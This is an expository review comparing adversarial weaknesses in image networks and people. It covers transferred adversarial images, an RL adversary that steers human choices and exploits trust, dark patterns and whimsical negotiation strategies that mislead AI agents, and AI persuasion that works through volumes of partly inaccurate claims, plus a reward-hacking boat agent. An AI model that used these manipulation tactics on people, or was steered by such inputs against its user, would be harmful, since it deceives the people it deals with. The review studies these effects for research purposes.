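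Another difference is that the network mislabels the altered omelette, possibly with high confidence, while the person still sees an omelette. The person chooses between two omelettes only because the experimenter requires an answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The experiments therefore show that the alterations influence people's choices, but not that they mislead people about what the pictures show.

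### Why people and networks lean the same way

The result fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks exploit faint patterns that really distinguish one class from another. If the alterations were only meaningless noise, people would have no reason to lean in the networks' direction. A person's visual system may have learned some of the same patterns but give them much less weight than the object's outline.

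A network does not have to closely resemble the visual cortex for its altered images to make people lean the same way it does. Veerabadran and colleagues altered images to mislead two networks trained on the same data, one convolutional and one based on self-attention. Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex in some ways, since both process small regions of the image first and combine them in later stages, while self-attention networks can relate any part of an image to any other part from the start. People leaned the predicted way on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional network's images and 52.5% with the self-attention network's, a difference that could be due to chance.

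When people directly compared the two kinds of image at ε = 16, they usually judged the self-attention network's image to be more like the target class. This network's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, and the network relied somewhat more on shape when it classified ordinary pictures. People's preferences correlated only weakly (0.16) with how strongly the alterations followed edges. These results suggest that an attack transfers better to people when it changes features that people already use.

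### Attacks built with more robust networks

Adversarial training should make a network more useful for making images that influence people, because it teaches the network to ignore many of the faint patterns that people also mostly ignore. To change such a network's answer, an attacker has to alter something more substantial, such as an edge or an outline.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that images optimised to control adversarially trained networks also affected people's behaviour. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that such effects extend to responses in the visual cortex of other primates, and Prince and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks gave researchers stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did. All three findings are given here as cited in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues,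 2026).

Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the activity of face-responsive neurons in macaque monkeys. They used the network to alter images, for instance to make those neurons respond to a human face as if it were a monkey's. Both monkeys and people showed the predicted effects. But the alterations were obvious enough that a person could have guessed how other people would answer, so the study doesn't show that subtle changes have large effects.

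*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) makes the strongest claim about small changes. Fort had helped develop a defence that combines a network's judgements of an image at several resolutions. Other researchers reported an attack that broke the defence almost completely, but a mistake in their code had let the changes build up to 160 steps, and they acknowledged the error. When Fort limited the changes to 8 steps, some of the images that still fooled the network also seemed to fool people. A lecture audience mostly called an altered image of a house a road and an altered image of the sea a mountain.

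This demonstration used two images and a short list of possible answers. Fort doesn't report how many people answered, or what they would have called the unaltered pictures. The task was probably hard even without the alterations, since Fort attacked a network trained on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The result is still plausible for some pictures of this size, and it fits Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that people would also misjudge some attacked CIFAR-10 images. If an alteration changes what a picture appears to show, a network that changes its answer has arguably not made a mistake.

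### Whether robust networks use the same categories as people

If robust networks and people respond to some of the same changes, the boundary between two classes might also be in the same place for both. Golan and colleagues (2020) tested something similar by making images that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified differently. According to Reznik and colleagues, people's answers tended to match those of the adversarially trained network. But when two adversarially trained networks classified an image differently, people often couldn't recognise anything in it.

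Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using an image generator trained on photographs, which kept the images object-like. They searched for images to which two of four adversarially trained networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". They produced 1,008 of these images from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

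On images made so that two networks would disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because a person's choice always matched exactly one of the two networks, but one network could have scored much higher than the others, and none did. If one network's boundaries had been in the same place as people's, people would have sided with it against each of the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case and found that such a network would have matched people about 86% of the time.

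The people largely agreed with one another. The majority choice of nine people who saw an image matched the tenth person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on the set of images. People therefore didn't disagree with the networks because the images were too ambiguous to classify.

Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a better measure of the difference. They matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not match people noticeably better. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the researchers searched for images that divide networks but not for images that divide people.

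Adversarial training constrained the four networks' answers only for images within 4 steps per pixel of a training photograph, which helps explain the result. Two networks can both withstand changes that small and still place the boundary between lions and garbage trucks differently for images far from any training photograph.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether networks that resemble human and primate vision are harder to attack. They compared 118 networks on 106 tests, some of which measure how well a network predicts recordings from the visual cortex or people's responses to images. On average, resemblance was only weakly related to robustness. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy, and similarity to people's behaviour explained about 7%, and only for the weakest attacks.

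A few individual tests predicted robustness much better. Some measure whether a network relies on an object's shape or its texture when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks that relied on shape tended to be more robust, although the paper's conclusion describes the link as a preference for texture. Hoak and colleagues changed each pixel by at most one step, so their results may not hold for stronger attacks. Their comparison also can't show whether training a network to use shape would make it more robust.

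### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

Networks can also be less sensitive than people to changes in an image. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping a network's answer the same. At the largest setting, the typical change was about 74 steps per colour value, and the pictures looked like coloured noise. The network still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence.

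In a small pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures and 88% of those with small changes. They recognised only 8% of those with the largest changes, and usually answered that they could not tell. That 8% is one correct answer out of 12, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Random noise of the same overall size had a similar effect on people.

Adversarial training didn't help. A network that correctly classified 45% of pictures under an ordinary attack kept its label on every heavily altered picture. This makes sense because adversarial training never rewards a network for dropping its label when the object disappears. A network can therefore be robust by the usual measure and still label a picture "ship" when people see only noise.

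### Comparison with optical illusions

People often compare adversarial examples to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. Like an adversarial example, it produces a predictable error in a visual system that is usually accurate. Illusions also show that people have visual weaknesses, some of which persist even when the viewer knows about the illusion and has plenty of time to look.

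Adversarial images differ substantially from familiar illusions. Elsayed and colleagues note that illusions generally don't look like slightly altered photographs, and that their designers don't produce them by calculating how to increase a network's error. The Müller-Lyer figure makes people misjudge a length, but they still know they are looking at lines, whereas an adversarial example makes a network misidentify the whole object. Elsayed and colleagues describe their images as a new class of illusion shared by people and networks, but when the perturbations are small, the effect on people is much weaker than that of a familiar illusion.

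### How much of the weakness is shared

The evidence that altered images sway people in the same direction as networks, on average, is fairly strong. It comes from three experiments with different controls and several hundred people in each, and it holds for every class tested. But across individual images, the correlation between how far an attack swayed people and how far it swayed a network not used to create it was only 0.13 to 0.29. Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how the images rank, so an image that fools a network badly may hardly affect people.

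The effect on people is small. At ε = 2, people's choices were 2 percentage points above chance, while the network's were 35.3 points above it. The attack was built against other networks, which the tested network probably resembled more closely than people do, in both training pictures and design. The difference therefore reflects how much people differ from networks, as well as how hard people are to fool.

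An attack built for one particular person might work much better. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have individual adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because nobody can search for them directly. Targeting made a large difference for the four networks in their study, which matched people's choices 65% to 72% of the time on images made to expose other networks, but far less often on images made to expose the network being tested. Nobody has yet tested people on images made to expose their individual weaknesses.

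Part of the remaining difference may come from the limits of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone point out that some adversarial changes are too small for a screen to display, let alone for a person to see, so an image that misleads a network but not a person doesn't always show that the two recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues reply that some attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose, and these still mislead networks but not people.

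Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four further reasons why people are harder to mislead. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs provides, and they use vision for many tasks besides naming objects. They perceive scenes as separate objects arranged in depth, and their visual cortex has many feedback connections. Studies they cite found that networks became more robust when researchers added training data, tasks, information about objects and depth, or feedback connections. Those studies tested only networks, so they don't show how much each factor contributes to people's resistance.

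## Can people's choices be steered by the methods that steer AI agents?

Subtly altered images shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points. But an attacker may have far more influence by controlling the rewards that follow each choice, the order in which situations come up, or the arguments a person hears. Researchers have searched for effective ways to influence people by these means, in some cases with the same methods that expose weaknesses in AI agents.

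### Training an opponent against a model of people

An adversarial policy needs a great deal of practice against one fixed agent, and nobody can make a person play that many games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore trained an opponent against a stand-in for people. Their method has three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions. Then train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict each person's next choice.
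2. Freeze this network and use reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the adversary. The adversary decides what the network meets next, such as which options will pay, and earns a reward when the network behaves as the researchers want.
3. Let the adversary set the rewards or trials for real people. The first network now makes no choices, but it can follow a person's choices and pass its summary to the adversary, which adapts to that person.

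This is the closest human parallel to an adversarial policy, because the opponent trains against a fixed victim and can act only within the rules of the task. However, it trains against a model of typical human behaviour, so it can find only the weaknesses that the model learned from ordinary play. Its tactics may also fail if people behave differently in the unusual situations it creates.

### Steering choices, errors and trust

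In one task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right, and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer one of them, the target. The network had been trained on data from 484 people. When 157 people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

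The adversary did this by placing the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. If someone has just won several times on the left and will almost certainly choose left again, a reward placed on the right counts towards the required 25 without the person seeing it. Once people had settled on the target, the adversary also rewarded them less often, which saved rewards for when they strayed from it.

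Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method against Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps an estimate of what each option is worth. They then tried each adversary on the other kind of player. These are the shares of choices that went to the target:

| Player | Adversary trained against Q-learning | Adversary trained against the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 73.4% | 55.2% |
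| Network model of people | 58.1% | 76.4% |
| Real people | Not tested | 70% |

In this task, the method steered both people and the program, but the tactics it found for one had little effect on the other, so their weaknesses differed.

The adversary's lead over chance fell from 26.4 points against the model to 20 against real people, so it kept about three-quarters of its effect. The altered images lost far more of their effect when shown to people instead of networks. One likely reason is that Dezfouli and colleagues built their attack from data on people, whereas the images were built to fool image classifiers. People could also see the rewards clearly but could hardly see the changes to the images.

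Another task tested whether people could hold back a response. They had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared, and it put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people in this condition made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, but the adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and didn't see how people responded.

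The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random did.

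Dezfouli and colleagues trained another trustee to make the two players' earnings equal. For example, if the investor sent 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both players with 20. This trustee played with 155 people, and the gap in earnings was smaller than with either of the other trustees. The same method can steer people towards a fair result. However, comparison with random repayment is a weak test of the selfish trustee, because an experienced human player might also have built up trust and then exploited it.

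### A hand-written rule that worked as well

Researchers can find this kind of weakness in people without a trained adversary. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition inviting researchers to bias people's choices in the same two-option task, with the same limit of 25 rewards for each option. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that produced the largest bias among 3,521 participants.

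Their rule relied on people's liking for regular patterns. At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward. The interval later grew to every third, fourth and fifth choice, so people always had a new pattern to work out. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. Across two versions of the rule, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the share that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved.

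*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that using quantitative models is the most successful way to engineer choices. Both results could hold if that conclusion applies only to reward schedules fixed in advance, since the pattern rule reacted to each choice.

Choosing one side 70% of the time isn't necessarily a mistake. If 25 rewards were scattered at random over 100 trials on each side, every way of choosing would earn 25 on average. The players' earnings are better evidence of harm. People who faced the pattern rule earned about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by tossing a coin, but those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that attachment to the pattern kept people from finding rewards on the other side.

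### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options themselves. A default, for example, is an option that takes effect unless the chooser declines it. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a text version of a game that people had played in an earlier study. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and players give up points to reveal them.

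When the game offered a basket as the default, people took it 88% of the time, but they ended up with the same basket only 51% of the time without that nudge. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default essentially every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people at 89% to 91%.

The gap was wider when the game suggested a random basket at the start. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after a basket had been chosen, people switched 34% of the time. Five models switched more often than people, one was similar, and two switched less often, 13% and 15% of the time.

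Being easily steered sometimes helped. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so it was often a good choice. Offering it raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180. Suggestions at the start were less helpful. GPT-4o matched people at 171 points without a suggestion, but with one, every model scored below 159 while people stayed at 172.

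These models are now old, but newer agents also respond strongly to defaults. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate software through its on-screen interface. They chose a target product 50% of the time with no nudge and 92% of the time when it was preselected. More reasoning made the agents somewhat less likely to accept the default (86% at a high level of reasoning) but more susceptible to social influence.

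People's strong response in the basket game may not carry over to everyday life either. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. After that correction, the estimated average effect of a nudge on people was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

### Manipulative web pages

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box for costly delivery. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents and a group of people on 600 artificial web tasks and 100 copied from real websites. They counted a dark pattern as successful if it produced its intended result, whether or not the user's task was also completed.

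On the artificial tasks, the patterns succeeded against people 31% of the time and against the agents 60% to 79% of the time. The difference depended heavily on the type of pattern:

| Type of pattern | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking in an extra item or cost | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| False urgency | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misleading wording or layout | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
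| Signs that others chose the option | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Obstacles to the preferred action | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Unwanted steps presented as necessary | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

People were about as easy to fool as the best agent when a site added something without telling them. Claims about other customers influenced them much less, perhaps because years of shopping online had taught them to ignore such claims.

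The artificial tasks may exaggerate the gap, because Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's results to make the patterns harder. But on the real websites, the patterns succeeded against people 33% of the time and against the agents 55% to 71% of the time. Companies presumably designed those patterns to work on people, so if anything, that comparison should have favoured the agents.

*SusBench* (2025), by contrast, inserted dark patterns into websites and found that 29 people and five agents avoided them at comparable rates. Several of the agents fell for 34% to 38% of the patterns, about half the rate in the DECEPTICON tests. With only 29 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between people and agents, but it should have detected a gap as large as the one in DECEPTICON. Whether agents are easier to manipulate than people therefore seems to depend on the agents and the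 patterns.

### Strange arguments in negotiations

Text inserted into an agent's inputs can redirect it away from what its user asked for. An opponent can also mislead an agent openly, by what it says in a negotiation. For *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research had a language model write about 30,000 bargaining strategies based on 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them on subjects unrelated to trade.

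The seller in Huang and colleagues' experiment owned ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between would benefit both. The researchers counted a loss when the seller accepted less than $4 a bean. In 1,000 games between two copies of GPT-5 with no special strategies, neither side took a loss.

When the buyer used the strange strategies, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. The models handled familiar bargaining tactics well. Huang and colleagues suspect that the strange strategies worked because safety training covers tactics that people would think of, so the models haven't learned how to respond to the others.

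The evidence is strong for the small model and weaker for the large ones. A run of 1,000 games without a loss is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3%, so GPT-5's increase may be small. But these rates are averages over thousands of strategies, and an attacker could reuse the few that worked best.

Huang and colleagues say that a person would dismiss these strategies at once, but they report no tests on people. The claim is plausible for the strangest strategies, but people sometimes believe invented rules and emergencies, which is how some frauds work. The experiment shows that unfamiliar arguments can mislead agents. To show that people are more resistant, researchers would need to test people in the seller's position, with real money at stake.

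### Persuasion by conversation

The persuasion experiments reverse these roles by having AI systems try to influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

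The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These are the average shifts compared with a chat about a neutral topic, in points:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
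| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

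The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of such claims predicted the size of the shift very well.

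The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Few people could check 37 claims in 15 minutes, so an AI system can exploit a limit that a slower human persuader would rarely reach.

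Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the policy experiments rated the same proposals again, usually about ten months later. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

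### Manipulation and ordinary influence

Persuasion by an AI system only partly fits the definition of an adversarial input. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues did involve a search for what works, since they gave the models the strategy that earlier research had found most effective. It's harder to say whether the people who were persuaded made a mistake, because there is no correct answer about which policies to support in the way that there is a correct label for an image of a dog. People who change their minds after learning something relevant haven't made a mistake.

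Manipulation differs from ordinary influence because it relies on something people would reject if they saw clearly what was moving them. If a shop's website adds insurance to the basket, for example, this works only as long as the customer doesn't notice. A shop assistant who says truthfully that one kettle uses half as much electricity as another is using ordinary influence, because the customer gets a reason that bears on the choice and would still accept it after seeing its effect on them.

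Cuvin and colleagues similarly count a design as a dark pattern only if it is intended to deceive or manipulate. This excludes honest advertising and pages that are merely badly made. But intention is hard to observe, and an AI system may make false claims that nobody planned.

By this standard, the adversary that hid rewards was manipulative, because it gave people a misleading sample of each option's rewards. So was the trustee that repaid generously at first in order to keep everything later. A default can be useful advice, as in the basket game, or manipulation that takes advantage of inattention. Persuasive conversations contain both kinds of influence, because some of their claims are true and relevant while others are false.

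### Testing whether an influence survives reflection

One way to separate the two is to check whether the effect survives when the person has time, the facts and a chance to reconsider. The person's own later judgement then serves as the standard, since there is no known correct answer to compare the choice with.

Suppose people who talked to an AI system rate a proposal at 63 and a control group rates it at 50. A day later, the researchers give both groups the same checked summary of the evidence, including corrections of any false claims, and ask again. If both groups now rate the proposal near 62, the conversation had mostly the same effect that the facts would have had anyway. If both rate it near 51, the conversation had swayed people in a way they didn't endorse once they knew more.

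If the groups stay at 63 and 51, the conversation may have included a good argument that the summary left out, or it may have created a belief that resists correction. To find out which, researchers could add any missing argument to the summary and see whether the control group's result changes.

People in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues had time but were given no checked facts, so the study answers only part of the question. The fading of the persuasive effects isn't evidence that the conversations were manipulative, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and the human persuaders' effects faded at least as much as the AI systems' did. A study could measure forgetting separately by having one group read an accurate summary at the start and tracking how quickly its effect fades.

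The same test applies to the choice tasks. Researchers could tell people that both squares had the same number of rewards and that the timing depended on their choices, then let them play again. If people then sampled both squares more evenly, their earlier preference had depended on not knowing how the task worked.

Experimenters can give agents the same test. Extra reasoning, which is something like time to think, made the screen-using agents only slightly less likely to accept defaults. Cherep and colleagues likewise found that asking models to reason step by step didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges. An experimenter could also supply the facts by telling the agent that the default was set at random, then ask it to choose again. An agent that still took the default nearly every time would be responding only to the label.

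## When is a comparison of human and machine failures fair?

Even when an agent and a person get the same facts and the same chance to reconsider, their tests usually differ in other ways. In the experiments described so far, people sometimes read instructions that agents didn't get, agents practised for hundreds of hours on games that were new to people, and attackers built images to fool networks and then tried them on people. These differences can create a gap in scores where abilities are equal, or hide a real difference in ability.

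### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to comparisons of human and machine failures. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, many English speakers can't follow "the cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away". They know the grammar, but the sentence overloads their working memory. Similarly, a delivery robot may have learned the way to a house but fail to reach it because a wheel is jammed.

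Developmental psychologists have a method for telling whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from difficulty acting on it. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands could explain this. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, so they apparently did expect unsupported objects to fall.

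The same method can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed this obstacle by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models only when a model succeeds. Researchers then ask whether the model really has the ability, but they seldom ask whether a failure had some cause other than a lack of ability.

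### Materials chosen for people

The choice of test materials can make a comparison unfair. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs and reduced their resolution until people could only just recognise the object. After one more small reduction, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points on average. The recognition rate of computer vision systems fell by only 14 points on the same crops, and the researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the systems lacked.

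But the researchers had chosen those crops by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with a network, shrinking each picture until the network could only just recognise it. At the next reduction, the probability the network assigned to the right answer dropped by 99 percentage points. People and the network both lose recognition abruptly, but on different parts of the picture.

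Firestone thought that people's advantage at judging whether two shapes are the same had also survived fair testing. In a 2018 study, nine networks did little or no better than chance at this task. People learned one problem of this kind from six examples, but the best network failed to learn it from a million. Funke and colleagues then trained a larger network that could already classify photographs, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 examples.

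Firestone knew of this result and called the solution inefficient. With only 1,000 examples, the larger network still did worse on these problems than on problems about where shapes were. But Funke and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to their first example, so the number of examples isn't a fair measure of how efficiently each learns.

### Success for the wrong reason

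Unfair tests can also make machines look more like people than they are. Funke and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a line closed on itself. It was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. When the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. A second network, which could use only small patches of each picture, still scored close to 90%, so the original task didn't require following the whole line.

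The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues call for severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it didn't work as people do. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), they consider the evidence that networks recognise objects as people do "remarkably weak", despite the networks' high accuracy. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* similarly warns that tests designed for people, such as exams, can rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may pass them by memorisation or shortcuts.

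### Comparative bias

Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of people. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and traces it to animal research. In some studies, children sat on a carer's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers of another species from behind plexiglass. Researchers who assumed that children didn't need a carer's support overlooked this difference.

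His clearest example for AI concerns rewards. An agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses without finishing the race, and critics took this as a sign that it didn't understand the task. But *Fallout 4* players have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few experience points. People who hear about this blame the game's design, not the players' understanding of it.

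The comparison shows that odd behaviour alone is weak evidence of missing competence, but it doesn't show that the two cases are equal. A player could probably explain the game's intended goal and go back to pursuing it, while nothing in the boat agent's behaviour suggests that it could do the same.

Buckner also questions how critics count human practice. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, at 10 to 12 images a second (roughly the frame rate of human vision), though most people would count the session as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner puts the fair count in the tens of thousands. This estimate is rough, but it shows why researchers need to examine the human side of a comparison as carefully as the machine side. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison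 studies* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for doing so.

### Instructions and practice

Language models have sometimes had less help than the people they were compared with. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Lampinen (2023, described by Millière and Rathkopf) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

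The models may have learned something from the examples besides what the task was. But the same is true of people and their training, so the second comparison is still fairer than the first.

Excuses for a model's failure also need testing. Language models did well on puzzles about how one string of letters relates to another, but worse when Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. Researchers can check this by supplying the tool. If the models then solve the puzzles, counting was the obstacle, and if they still fail, the excuse becomes much less plausible.

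### The dispute over long puzzles

In 2025, a dispute began over reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave these models puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

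Every model solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were far from their limit of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, as stated in some of their outputs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of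 Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also judges that 30,000 tokens were enough for eight disks.

Stopping early does not explain every failure either. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. It kept making invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished, although the solution takes 127 moves.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that the test included unsolvable puzzles. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that models already failed with three pairs,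 which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials for a firm estimate, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. The test measured only whether the models knew the method, which is a different skill from carrying it out for hundreds of steps.

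Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would solve 53% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. A person who knew the method might also slip while writing out the 511 moves for nine disks, but Shojaee and colleagues compared the models only with one another. Their results are good evidence that these models, which are now old, were unreliable at long exact procedures, but weaker evidence that they couldn't reason.

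### What an attacker can do only to a network

A fair comparison is harder when someone is searching for failures. An attacker who has a network's weights can copy it, run thousands of copies at once and query them millions of times. The attacker can also reset the network after each attempt, so that it has no memory of earlier ones, and replay the same moment with a slightly different input.

The adversarial blocker that made simulated runners fall trained for less than 3% as long as its victim, but 3% of even the shortest training run in that study is about 20 million steps. A person making one decision a second for eight hours a day would need almost two years to make that many decisions, and would learn about the opponent during that time.

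Gradients widen the gap further, because one calculation gives the effect on a network's output of slightly changing each of a picture's 150,528 colour values. To measure these effects on a person, an experimenter would have to change each value and record the answers. Even if a change moved the person's choices by a whole percentage point, detecting it would take about 10,000 answers, or 1.5 billion for all the values. Some searches need far fewer queries because they change many values at once, and Buckner notes that attackers can fool networks without access to their weights. But those methods still need either many more queries than a person could answer or a similar network on which to develop the attack.

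The best substitute so far for a real person is a model of human behavior, because an attacker can copy and reset it. Dezfouli and colleagues used such a model to steer people's choices between two squares.

### Why the lack of strong human examples is weak evidence

Nobody has found a slight change to a clear photograph that reliably makes people see a different object when they have unlimited time to look. How strongly this suggests that no such change exists depends on how likely researchers would have been to find one if it did. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that one exists. The failure to find one lowers that probability to 44% if the searches so far had a 20% chance of succeeding, and to 9% if they had a 90% chance.

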